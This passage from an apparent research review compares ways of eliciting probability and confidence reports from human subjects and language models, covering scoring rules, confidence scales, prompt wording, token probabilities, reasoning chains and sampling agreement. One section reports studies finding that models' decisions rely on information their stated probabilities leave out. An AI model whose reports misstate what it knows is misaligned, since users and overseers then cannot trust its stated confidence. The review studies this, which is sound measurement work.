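Misreports like these can change a study's conclusions. Muriel Niederle and Lise Vesterlund found in 2007 that men chose to compete more often than women who performed equally well, partly because men were more confident of winning. Danz and colleagues repeated the experiment online. Participants added two-digit numbers, first for a fixed payment per correct sum and then in a four-person tournament in which only the winner earned money. They then chose one of the two schemes for another round, and at the end reported how likely they thought they were to have come first, second, third or fourth. The binarized rule determined the payment for these reports, and only one of the two groups saw the payoff numbers.

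| | Without payoff details | With payoff details |
|---|---|---|
| Women's reported chance of coming first, compared with men's | 15 points lower | 4 points lower |
| Women's rate of entering the tournament, compared with men's | 26 points lower | 36 points lower |
| The same entry gap after adjusting for reported confidence | 15 points lower | 38 points lower |

All these comparisons hold performance constant. Taken alone, the left column supports the original study's conclusion that men were more confident and that confidence explained part of the gap in competing. The right column suggests that confidence did not clearly differ between men and women and did not help explain the gap in competing.

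Danz and colleagues attribute the change to the pull toward the middle. In the group without payoff details, men's reports were further from an even split across the four ranks, so they had further to move. The pull also grows with distance from the middle in the urn experiment. If a report is a weighted average of the true probability and 50 percent, the estimated weight on 50 percent is 0.29 for true chances of 20 and 80 percent, and 0.15 for 30 and 70 percent. On average, people would therefore report about 71 percent for a true chance of 80 percent and 67 percent for a true chance of 70 percent, which makes the two hard to tell apart.

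The difference between the two confidence gaps in the replication could be chance. It is 11 points, with a standard error of about 8, and the replication had 142 participants. The result without payoff details is supported by a separate study with 263 participants. That study used the original, simpler question, with payment for guessing one's rank correctly, and again found that men were more confident and that this explained part of the gap in entry.

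### Payment can still help

Every group in the urn experiment could win the $8, including the most accurate one. The experiment compared groups given different amounts of information about the payment, so the results don't show that researchers should stop paying for accurate beliefs.

Danz and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which paid reports were better than unpaid ones, and rules that reward truth produced better reports than rules that don't. Depending on the experiment, the better reports were closer to the actual outcomes, closer to known probabilities or more consistent with what people then did. Hossain and Okui's original tests also favored the binarized rule over the quadratic one. The binarized rule can improve on the quadratic rule and still bias reports when researchers explain it in full.

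Charles Holt and Angela Smith compared three payment methods in 2016 with a similar urn task. The best one asked people for the odds at which a lottery would be as attractive to them as a bet on the event. Its instructions explained why it was best to answer truthfully but didn't show how each report would change the chance of winning, while the instructions for the quadratic rule included a payoff table. The better method also came with fewer numbers, which fits the urn results but makes it hard to tell whether the method itself or the fewer numbers helped.

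Danz and colleagues suggest asking people coarser questions with a more obvious reward. For example, a researcher could ask people which outcome is most likely and pay them only if they are right.

### Giving models a known probability

Researchers can also test language models with known probabilities. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) adapts the two-urn task for models, though mainly to study how they weigh other people's reports. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison with the human experiments. Its prompts contain a table of past cases, each with a yes-or-no outcome, and the model reports the probability of "yes" for a new case. In the easiest version, the cases have no features, so if 36 of 50 were "yes", the right answer is 72 percent. In harder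 versions, each case has up to five features, and the probability depends on how many are present.

The prompt for the probability describes a quadratic scoring rule. In separate prompts, the model makes nine decisions with stated losses, each of which makes one action best above a certain probability and the other action best below it. Sun and colleagues then split the model's total loss into two parts:

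$$R_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{L(a_{\text{report}},p^*)-L(a^*,p^*)}_{\text{wrong probability}}+\underbrace{L(a_{\text{chosen}},p^*)-L(a_{\text{report}},p^*)}_{\text{action does not fit the report}}$$

Here $p^*$ is the correct probability, $L$ is the expected loss, $a^*$ is the best action, $a_{\text{report}}$ is the action that would be best if the reported probability were correct, and $a_{\text{chosen}}$ is the action the model chose.

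With no features or one feature, GPT-5.5 at medium reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models at high effort made no costly errors of either kind. A reported probability counts as wrong here only if it would lead to the wrong action. But the correct probabilities ran from 2 to 98 percent in small steps, so a consistent shift toward the middle or the top would have crossed some decision thresholds. These models could report a simple known probability under a described scoring rule, which many of the students failed to do.

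With three or five features, the reported probabilities contained errors. These aren't necessarily misreports, because the models may have reported sensible probabilities for a different assumption about the data. The prompt doesn't specify that only the number of features matters, and the errors shrank when Sun and colleagues scored the same reports against a rule based on which features were present. The students never faced this ambiguity because the number they had to report was on the screen.

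GPT-5.5 did worse without reasoning, mainly in its decisions, which often didn't fit its reports even in the easy versions. Sun and colleagues then gave it the probability directly, so it only had to choose the better action. With medium reasoning it was reliable, and without reasoning it chose the action that fit the probability 87 to 90 percent of the time. People had similar trouble when they chose among pairs of winning chances and mostly missed the best one, though the model's task was easier because it had two actions to choose from instead of 11 nearly equal pairs. In both cases, someone who saw only the choices could mistake trouble with the payoffs for a wrong belief.

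*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also compares the probabilities models report with how they act when the prompt states a decision threshold. Capable models reported informative probabilities, but they didn't always act consistently with both those probabilities and the instructions. This inconsistency had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

### A described payoff is not a payment

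A model can't collect the $8, so it has no obvious reason to hedge. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) add, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, that any assumption about a model's preferences is hard to justify. A payoff in a prompt is better understood as an instruction about which answers count as good. A scoring rule used as a training reward differs because training changes the model.

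A model could still imitate people who hedge, because its training text includes plenty of human reasoning about bets. Repeating the urn experiment with models would test this directly. The models would get the same induced probability with full payoff details, with a general statement that honesty gives the best payoff, and with no mention of payoffs.

Yamin and colleagues get around the problem of incentives by testing reports against decisions without assuming what the model values. They gave models medical cases and asked in separate conversations for the probability of a condition and for a decision. If the reported probability contains everything the model knows about the patient's condition, the decision should add nothing to a forecast of whether the patient has it:

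$$\Pr(\text{condition}\mid\text{report},\text{decision})=\Pr(\text{condition}\mid\text{report})$$

In the tests, the models based their decisions partly on information that their reports had left out, which is a form of misreport. The difference was small for the strongest models.

### Three formats and three rankings

With ordinary questions, researchers can still check whether different ways of asking give the same ranking of answers. Ghosh and colleagues did this with five small Qwen2.5 models. They asked for one of the five labels from "certain" to "no idea", for a number from 0 to 100, and for a choice between answering and passing. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass earned nothing.

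These points imply a threshold. If $p$ is the chance of being right, answering earns on average

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot(-2)=3p-2$$

This is positive when $p$ is above two-thirds, so to score the most points, a model should answer above 67 percent confidence and pass below it.

Ghosh and colleagues decided in advance that formats measuring the same thing should have rank correlations of at least 0.60 with one another. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the choice, and −0.069 between the number and the choice. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable because a fine-grained score can't correlate perfectly with a yes-or-no choice. If a model passes on a quarter of the questions, the highest possible rank correlation is about 0.75. The bunching of the numbers near 100 also pushes correlations toward zero, but it can't explain a negative correlation,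 and the margin of error for −0.069 excludes zero.

When the models stated a confidence of 90 percent or more, they still passed 26.8 percent of the time if they had the option. Many of these passes were probably good decisions, because the models had overstated their confidence. If the stated confidence were accurate, answering would earn an average of at least 0.7 points, and passing would be a mistake. But the models were right on only 28 percent of the questions in the study's main comparison, and answering everything at that accuracy would lose about 1.2 points per question.

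This doesn't show that the models used the payoffs. They may have passed because the prompt allowed it, just as Kumaran's models abstained more often when a warning encouraged them to. Changing the penalty would help separate the two explanations. If a wrong answer loses $k$ points, the threshold becomes $k/(1+k)$, which is 50 percent for a penalty of 1 and 90 percent for a penalty of 9. A model that uses the payoffs should pass more often as $k$ rises, and its stated confidence should stay the same.

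### What the scale does to the number

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) changed only the numbers at the two ends of the confidence scale. They tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on exam questions, school arithmetic and questions about common misconceptions. They always told the models that the lowest number meant no confidence and the highest meant absolute certainty.

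On the usual scale from 0 to 100, the three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of each model's confidence reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 in 68 percent of cases and was right in 79 percent of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95 and was right in 85 percent of those cases.

Dai and Wang then raised the lowest number on the scale to 60, so 70 percent confidence became 88, which is 70 percent of the way from 60 to 100. A model that understood the new scale would spread its reports over the whole range from 60 to 100. Instead, the middle 90 percent of GPT-5.2's reports narrowed from about 12 points on the original scale to about 3 on the new one. If it had ignored the change and given the same numbers as before, they would still have covered about 12. All six models also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

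A preference for round numbers explains part of this. On a scale from 0 to 73, between 71 and 83 percent of reports were multiples of five, compared with about 20 percent if the models had used the scale evenly. On a scale from 3 to 38, some models often gave numbers outside the scale, and 21 percent of the smaller Qwen3 model's reports were clearly out of range. Dai and Wang suspect that models favor certain numbers because those numbers are common in their training text. People may like round numbers too, but they would rarely answer outside the scale.

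The scale from 0 to 20 worked best. To compare scales, Dai and Wang used meta-$d'$, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates a respondent's right answers from its wrong ones. They computed it from the shares of right and wrong answers with confidence above a cutoff:

$$\text{meta-}d'=\Phi^{-1}(\text{share of right answers above})-\Phi^{-1}(\text{share of wrong answers above})$$

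The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a distance on the normal curve, so a score of zero means no separation. Across the six models and an older Llama model, meta-$d'$ averaged 1.34 with a scale from 0 to 5, 1.59 with 0 to 20, and 1.51 with 0 to 100.

The improvement from 0–100 to 0–20 is small, and the method may account for some of it. The cutoffs were 90 and 95 percent of the way up each scale. Ten whole numbers lie above the 90 percent cutoff on a 0–100 scale, but only one does on a 0–10 scale. The same cutoff can therefore divide a model's answers differently on different scales even if its confidence hasn't changed. AUROC would be a fairer comparison because it doesn't need a cutoff.

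Coarse scales don't seem to help models the way Danz and colleagues hope coarse questions will help people. The 0–5 scale was the worst for every model. But Danz and colleagues' proposal depends on both fewer options and a clear reward for the right answer, and the models had no reward.

The experiments asked people and models for different things, so they don't show that people have a bias toward the middle and models have the opposite one. The students reported a probability that was on the screen, while the models in the scale experiment reported the chance that their own answers were right. A model's stated confidence rises when an answer appears to be its own, and a known probability about past cases isn't the model's answer. The reasoning models that Sun and colleagues tested didn't shift their reports toward the top of the scale when given simple known probabilities. The closest parallel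 is that in both groups, details that should have no effect on an honest report changed the reports a lot.

### Praise, criticism and a talking toaster

The text around a question can matter as much as its scale. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the questions they gave to three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Some remarks were claims that the model's last answers had been full of mistakes, some were praise and some were nonsense, including one about a philosophical conversation with a toaster.

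| Remark before the question | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Nonsense | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise, criticism and nonsense all raised stated confidence slightly, by 0.2 to 0.4 points out of 10. If the models had treated the criticism as evidence about their ability, their confidence should have fallen. Nonsense had about the same effect as criticism, so most of the increase seems to come from having extra text in the prompt, whatever its tone. Praise may have added a little more.

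The drop in correlation is larger, but part of it may reflect changed beliefs rather than worse reports. The remarks came before the question, so they could have changed the probabilities of the answers as well as the confidence the models stated. Zhang and colleagues also told the models to make their stated confidence reflect their token probabilities, but this made no clear difference to either figure.

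Example scores in a prompt also affect the confidence scores a model gives. The prompts for base models included two sample questions with answers and confidence scores. When one of the sample scores was very high, the models gave mostly 8s, 9s and 10s. When the two sample scores were identical, the models' own scores varied less and matched the token probabilities less well. Scores that were close but different, such as 5 and 6, worked best. This looks similar to the way an arbitrary number can pull people's estimates toward it, although a model may also treat the examples as instructions about what kind of score to give.

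### Tests that found stability

Other tests suggest that stated confidence hardly depends on wording. Xia and colleagues requested answers using ten versions of the instructions and compared the confidence scores from versions that led to equivalent answers. The standard deviation of those scores averaged about one percentage point on science exam questions and two on questions about obscure facts.

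Dai and Wang also found little effect when they asked GPT-5.2 to act as a well-calibrated forecaster. Reversing the labels at the ends of the scale made its confidence slightly less informative. In both cases, the advantage of the 0–20 scale stayed the same.

A confidence score that never changed would be perfectly stable, so Xia and colleagues also measured whether confidence changed when the meaning of the answer did. They calculated how much more confidence typically differed between two answers with different meanings than between two answers with the same meaning. For stated confidence, the gap was only 0.03 on the science questions and 0.07 on the obscure facts. For P(True), it was 0.18 and 0.25. P(True) was a little less stable under rewording, at 0.95 and 0.93, but it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of the stability of stated confidence therefore comes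 from models giving nearly the same score to everything.

This also helps reconcile the paraphrase tests with the low correlations between formats. Suppose a model says either 90 or 95 percent and picks between them at random each time the wording changes. The standard deviation is about 0.025, so the model gets a stability score of roughly 0.975, even though the ranking of its answers under one wording is unrelated to the ranking under another. With a high stability score, a user can expect the model to claim about the same confidence under most wordings. But the score doesn't show that the ranking will hold, and a user needs the ranking to find the least reliable answers.

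## When do token probabilities misstate confidence?

A token probability measures how likely particular words are after particular text, not how likely a claim is to be true. It understates a model's confidence when the model would have worded the same answer differently, and overstates it when the preceding text already reveals the answer. In one experiment, changing the prompt raised the average score for the same answers from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had produced them.

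### Turning several tokens into one score

If "Uruguay" is a single token, its score is just that token's probability. Most answers are longer, and each token has its own probability given the question $x$ and the tokens before it. The probability of the whole answer $y$ is the product

$$P(y\mid x)=\prod_{l=1}^{L}P(y_l\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{l-1})$$

If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.36, which is how often the model would write exactly those tokens at a temperature of 1. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) point out in *The Cost of Reasoning* that the product shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, although the model was fairly sure of every one. The usual remedy is the geometric mean, which is the $L$-th root of the product for an answer of $L$ tokens. For the three tokens above, it is 0.71.

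| Rule | Tokens at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 | The same, plus two tokens at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Geometric mean | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Ordinary average | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| First token only | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The two extra tokens might complete a name that could hardly continue any other way. They add no evidence that the answer is right, but they raise the geometric mean by ten points because the 0.5 then carries less weight. Using only the first token's probability leaves out the 0.5.

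### One answer in many wordings

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, pointed out that different wordings of an answer compete for probability. If a model splits its probability between "computer" and "PC", each gets less than the idea they share, and a wrong answer with only one common wording can come out ahead. To get the probability of a meaning $k$, a researcher would have to add up every string $z$ that expresses it:

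$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_{z\,:\,\text{meaning}(z)=k}P(z\mid x)$$

Suppose a model is asked which country won, and it gives "Uruguay" a probability of 0.58, other phrasings of that answer, such as "The winner was Uruguay", 0.12, "Argentina" 0.20 and "Brazil" 0.10. Its probability of naming Uruguay is 0.70, so the token probability of "Uruguay" alone is too low by 0.12.

Competition between wordings can distort the confidence score without changing which answer ranks first. The 2023 paper *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* shows that, in multiple-choice questions, the top answer can't change if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose the only options were "Uruguay", with probability 0.58, and "Argentina", with 0.20. The gap would be 0.38 and the outside probability 0.22, so Uruguay would stay ahead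 even if all the outside strings meant Argentina. But the two listed probabilities would show only that the model's total probability for Uruguay was between 0.58 and 0.80.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) estimated the total probability of all wordings of an answer, which are too many to list, by sampling 50 answers per question and grouping them by meaning. Base models were well calibrated in nearly all of these tests, whether they answered in a word or a full sentence. A sentence can be worded in far more ways, so any single string would have scored much lower. Because the grouped score stayed calibrated, the result suggests that much of the difference between short and long answers comes from wording rather than confidence.

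### When the reply opens with something else

Many multiple-choice tests use only the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) checked whether the most probable first-token letter matched the option the model chose in its written reply. On general exam questions, the two differed 51 percent of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model and 9 to 15 percent of the time for three models from Mistral. The Llama model scored 41.0 percent when graded on its written answers and 34.9 percent when graded on its first tokens.

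Chat models often start a reply with a word like "Sure" instead of an answer letter, or refuse to answer. If "Sure" has a probability of 0.97, "C" has 0.02 and "A" has 0.01, rescaling the two letters' probabilities to sum to 1 gives C a confidence of 67 percent. That figure describes only the rare replies that start with a letter, and the model may well choose A after "Sure". The letters' probabilities also depend on the prompt. When Wang and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model opinion questions with a sample format that ended in "Answer: C", C had the highest first-token probability about 85 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent under another prompt.

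Even when the first token is a letter, it may not be an answer, because "A" can also open an ordinary sentence such as "A common mistake is ...". *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) calls this misinterpretation and proposes writing the beginning of the reply for the model, so that an option letter is the natural next token.

Newer chat models can also assign very high probability to an uninformative opening. In *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026), the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its top first token an average probability of 0.995. When the researchers forced it to start with lower-ranked tokens, down to the twentieth, it solved nearly as many school arithmetic problems. The 0.995 therefore reflected how the model would begin its solution and had little to do with whether the solution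 would be right.

### The same answers after different prompts

Kim and Kang, who tested supplied answers and showed that spelling affects stated confidence, also measured how much the scoring context matters. They used the same five models and four question sets, which gave 20 settings with 734 to 1,155 answers each. The models answered in their own words, even on the two sets that are normally multiple choice.

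Each model responded to a prompt from Tian and colleagues with a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Kim and Kang then changed only the text before the guess, keeping the guess, the stated confidence and the right-or-wrong label fixed. They recomputed the geometric mean of the guess's token probabilities, so any change in that mean came from the preceding text.

| Text before the answer | Average token score | AUROC |
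|---|---|---|
| The question and "Answer:", both in the user's turn | 0.149 | 0.568 |
| The question, with "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn | 0.185 | 0.549 |
| An instruction to give only a short guess, then "Answer:" | 0.562 | 0.722 |
| The full prompt that produced the answer, then "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence was the same in both contexts, so its AUROC stayed at 0.702. It ranked the answers better than token probability after a bare question, but worse after the full prompt. The AUROC of token probability was higher after the full prompt in all 20 settings. In eight of them, the better measure switched from stated confidence to token probability, and the margins of error excluded a tie in both contexts.

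The measure with the lower ECE also changed in eight settings. The token score's average ECE was almost the same after a bare question (0.309) as after the full prompt (0.308), but the errors mostly ran in opposite directions. The average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 settings after the bare question and above it in all 20 after the full prompt. The full prompt gave the better calibrated score in eight of the ten settings where the models got more than half the answers right, and in none of those where they got fewer than half right. ECE was therefore lower in whichever context happened to put the scores near the models' accuracy.

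Rescaling the scores alone cannot explain the AUROC results, because it would leave the answers in the same order. For AUROC to rise by 0.189, at least 19 percent of the pairs of a right and a wrong answer must have changed order, on average. A chat model might reply to a bare question with a full sentence, so the score of a bare name partly depends on how likely the model is to reply with just a name. If that likelihood varies from question to question, it will distort the ranking. Kim and Kang didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits what they found when they broke the prompt into parts.

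### Which words in the prompt matter

They built up the full prompt in steps, starting from the question with "Answer:" at the start of the model's turn. Replacing "Answer:" with "Guess:" raised the AUROC by 0.062. The instruction to give only a short guess added 0.109, and the rest of the template added 0.040. Asking for a probability lowered the AUROC by 0.002 but raised the average score from 0.663 to 0.732. The effect of each edit depends on the order in which the edits are made. The short-guess instruction produced the largest gain in both orders tested, but it added 0.173 when "Answer:" stayed in place until the last step.

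Two prompts that don't ask for confidence can therefore give very different scores, so researchers need to report more than that they read token probabilities "without a confidence request". Kim and Kang reviewed 12 published studies that used 15 methods of obtaining a score from probabilities or samples. Of the 11 methods with a stated scoring context, six used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and five used one that did. These differences in prompts may explain some of the disagreement over which measure is better.

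The full prompt also biases the scores. The models always wrote their most likely token, so an answer has an advantage in the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang collected a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction alone, and looked at the questions where a model's two answers differed. The answer from the full prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other one in the full prompt, but 0.121 lower with the short-guess instruction alone. The better ranking still appeared with the second set of answers, which had an AUROC of 0.573 after a bare question and 0.775 after the short-guess instruction.

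When the models saw lettered options and had to reply with a letter, the context mattered much less. The AUROC shifted by 0.043 on average, and the context never changed which measure ranked better. In this format, even the simpler prompt limits the reply to a letter, and each option has one short label, so there is little room for competition between wordings. The exception was Qwen3.5 9B, whose ECE comparison still shifted by 0.148 on one set of questions and 0.343 on the other.

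The shift with free answers was at least as large in four bigger models, up to Qwen2.5 72B. In base models, the shift was about half as large when measured by ECE and had no consistent direction when measured by AUROC. The comparison with base models is weaker because several of them often ignored the requested format, and Kim and Kang had to drop most of those models' answers.

The answers already existed when they were scored, so these results don't show that the prompt changed what the model believed when it answered. Each score was correct for its own context, but the bare-question score mostly measures the wrong thing because it depends on whether the model would reply with just those words. Kim and Kang recommend that a system deciding whether to show its own answer use the token probability computed with the prompt that produced the answer. In every setting, a correction fitted to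 scores from one context worked less well on scores from the other context than a correction fitted to those scores.

Scoring the wrong string can also make the measure look better than it is. When Kim and Kang scored the reference answer instead of the model's own answer, the AUROC with the full prompt rose from 0.757 to 0.783. The reference answer scored high when the model had given a similar answer and low when it hadn't, so the measure was using information from the answer key.

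### Why tuned models look certain

Base models learn to predict text, and their training penalizes both too much and too little probability. If a continuation turns up in a fraction $q$ of similar passages and the model gives it probability $p$, the average penalty is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$$

This is lowest at $p=q$. Training that rewards good answers has no such balance. Suppose a model has two possible answers, the first is right 70 percent of the time, and each right answer earns one point. A model that gives the first answer with probability $p$ earns on average

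$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

A model that gives the first answer with probability $p=0.7$, matching how often that answer is correct, earns 0.58 points on average, while a model that always gives it earns 0.70. Training on this reward therefore raises the probability toward 1, although the answer is still wrong 30 percent of the time. Developers often also penalize the model for moving too far from its earlier behavior, which limits the increase.

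Nakkiran and colleagues extend the first argument from tokens to meanings. If a base model gives 70 percent to an answer that is right 60 percent of the time, it could reduce its training penalty by lowering the probability of every wording of that answer. To do so, it needs some information, before it writes the first word, about which answer it will give. They expect a model to be calibrated when it has this information and has learned only from text prediction. In one of their tests, the base version of a Mistral model and a version trained to imitate good replies were better calibrated than a third version, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Imitation may sometimes harm calibration too, since *BaseCal* (2026) cites earlier studies that found overconfidence after instruction tuning as well as after RLHF.

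Option probabilities can be severely overconfident. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, tuning and the chat format together raised the ECE of Gemma 3 4B's option probabilities from 0.062 to 0.421 and gave it a Brier score of 0.416. The model got 42 percent of the questions wrong, so both figures are about what it would get by assigning 100 percent to every answer it chose. Most of the increase in ECE came from tuning, since the chat format added less than 0.03 on average across the six models. Kumaran and colleagues needed a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate GPT-4o's option probabilities, which lowers a raw 0.99 to about 0.75 when there are two options.

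### An answer after written reasoning

When a model reasons in writing first, the token probability of its answer depends on the reasoning $r$ as well as the question. To get the model's confidence given the question alone, one would have to average over all the reasoning it might have written:

$$P(a\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(a\mid x,r)$$

Suppose a model answers Uruguay in 70 percent of its attempts at the World Cup question and Argentina in the other 30 percent, and at the end of each attempt it gives its answer a probability of 0.99. A researcher who reads the last tokens of one attempt sees 0.99 for either answer, but the probability of Uruguay averaged over all attempts is about 0.70. The 0.99 measures how well the answer follows from the reasoning, so it can be high even when a mistake in the reasoning makes the answer wrong.

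Welch and colleagues tested this on models that answer questions about images. They scored each measure by how much the error rate falls when the least confident answers are removed, as a share of the fall with a perfect ranking. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than removing answers at random. On mathematical questions about pictures, two versions of Qwen3-VL 8B had these results for the product of the answer's token probabilities:

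| How the model answers | Accuracy | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 63.6% | 0.432 |
| After reasoning, when the prompt asks for it | 70.4% | 0.219 |
| After reasoning, in a version trained to reason | 80.3% | 0.011 |

The models got more answers right, but their token probabilities became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones, because probabilities rose for both. Confidence was lower when the reasoning was longer, so length doesn't explain the rise. Instead, probabilities were higher when the final answer appeared more often in the reasoning, even among wrong answers.

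Welch and colleagues tested whether these mentions caused the poor ranking, using 3,900 image questions that require outside knowledge. They hid every mention of the final answer in the reasoning, then scored the same answer again. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without any reasoning. Hiding the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This is good evidence that the model was partly copying its answer from the reasoning. The result is less clear for mathematics, where hiding random tokens made the ranking much worse, presumably because each step of a calculation matters.

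The reasoning's influence on the final tokens may also explain why token probability lost its advantage over stated confidence in some of Kumaran's tests on reasoning models.

### Scoring the reasoning as well

One could instead combine the probabilities of all the tokens in the reasoning. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tried this with eight open models on four sets of mathematics problems. The ECE averaged 0.393 when they took the geometric mean of the probabilities and 0.424 when they took the ordinary average. Much of a written solution consists of grammar and copied numbers that are easy to predict, so a few doubtful steps hardly lower the average. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) found that average confidence over a chain of reasoning helps separate right chains from wrong ones, but warned that it can hide stretches of low confidence.

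An earlier method selects the tokens that matter most for the answer and multiplies only their probabilities. This improved calibration, but the probabilities may not be the reason. When Li and colleagues replaced every selected probability with the same constant, so that the score depended only on the number of tokens selected, calibration generally improved further on the Qwen2.5 models. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about the filter proposed in *Deep Think with Confidence*. On the chains it studied, much of what the filter detected was length. A long solution may be a useful sign that a problem is hard for the model, but counting tokens measures length with less computation.

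### The case for token probability

Despite these problems, token probability is often the best single guide to whether a short answer is right. In the commit-or-abstain experiments on models that answered without reasoning, Kumaran found AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for the token probability of the chosen option, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. The questions were multiple-choice, which avoids most of the problems caused by differences in wording.

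Whether a model answers also seems to depend on a signal like this. In one test, Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option to abstain in the second round. Each rise of 0.1 in its calibrated first-round probability lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. At a probability of about 0.77, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. This probability had about ten times as large an effect as the question's difficulty, measured by how often GPT-4o got it right over 20 runs.

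In one experiment, steering Gemma 3 27B's hidden state changed its abstention rate from 66.5 percent at the strongest push toward low confidence to 7.0 percent at the strongest push toward high confidence. About two-thirds of the effect was estimated to come from probability moving between the abstain option and the real answers, and about a quarter from a change in how readily the model abstained at a given level of confidence.

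Part of this link is built into the test. Abstaining was a fifth option, and the models chose among the five by their token probabilities. When a model gives one answer a high probability, less is left for abstaining, whether or not the model checks its confidence. Abstaining also improved accuracy only a little. GPT-4o got 63.7 percent of all the questions right. When it could abstain, it did so on more than half of them and got 69.1 percent of the rest right.

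In a further experiment, the models were told to answer only if they were more than a certain percentage confident. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its first-round probabilities still predicted which questions it would skip. This is harder to explain by competition between options alone, because the model had to combine its confidence with a number in the prompt. It combined them inaccurately, still abstaining about half the time when its calibrated probability was 80 percent and the threshold was 46 percent.

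## What does agreement among sampled answers miss?

Agreement among sampled answers misses any error that a model makes consistently. A model that gives the same wrong answer ten times gets the same score as one that gives the same right answer ten times. In the small Qwen2.5 models, agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence or the linear probe did. The score also depends on the temperature, the prompt and the method used to decide which answers mean the same thing.

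### From ten answers to one number

If a researcher samples $n$ answers in separate runs and groups those that mean the same thing, sampling agreement is the largest group's share. Semantic entropy uses all the groups. If group $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the answers, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when all the answers fall in one group and rises as they spread out. The ten World Cup answers (seven "Uruguay", two "Argentina" and one "Brazil") have an entropy of 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Pishehvar and colleagues divide the entropy by $\ln n$, the highest possible value for $n$ answers, which gives 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1.

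| Sizes of the groups | Agreement | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 7 and 3 | 0.7 | 0.61 |
| 7, 2 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| 7, 1, 1 and 1 | 0.7 | 0.94 |

Entropy is calculated for the question as a whole, so it is the same whichever answer the user sees. If a user sees "Argentina", the entropy is still 0.80, although only two of the ten runs gave that answer. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sampling methods in general.

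Grouping sampled answers counts different wordings of the same answer together, so the probability isn't split among them. It also doesn't rely on the model stating its own confidence, so patterns in how the model uses percentages don't affect the result.

Ten samples give a rough score. If the model would give "Uruguay" in a share $p=0.7$ of all possible runs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{10}}\approx0.14$$

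With 50 samples it would be 0.06. The score is also biased upward, because it counts whichever answer appears most often. When a model is evenly split between two answers, ten samples will usually contain more of one than the other, so the average score is 0.62 instead of 0.5.

Small samples also make semantic entropy too low, so the model looks too certain, because rare answers often don't turn up. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, borrowed a correction that ecologists use to estimate how many species they haven't seen. If $n$ answers fall into $k$ groups, and $f_1$ of those groups have a single member, the estimated total number of groups is $kn/(n-f_1)$. For ten answers in groups of 7, 2 and 1, the estimate is about 3.3 groups.

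McCabe and colleagues combined this with a second estimate, based on how strongly the answers imply one another, and used the result to correct the entropy estimated from ten samples. The true entropy is unknown, so they compared the corrected estimate with one from 100 samples. The correction reduced the mean squared error for all five models on all four sets of questions, by about a third on questions that require combining several facts and by more than half on biomedical questions.

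### The temperature sets the level

Suppose the answer is a single token, and at a temperature of 1 the model gives "Uruguay" a probability of 0.7 and the other two countries 0.2 and 0.1. If only the temperature changes, the expected share of sampled answers that are "Uruguay" rises to 0.91 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.52 at 2.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues measured this effect in a model trained to predict news events (*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, 2026). The model answered 296 questions ten times at each of ten temperatures. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, average agreement fell from 66 to 30 percent, while the accuracy of individual answers stayed at about 37 percent and stated confidence near 50 percent. Agreement was therefore well above accuracy at a temperature of 0.2 and below it at about 1.6.

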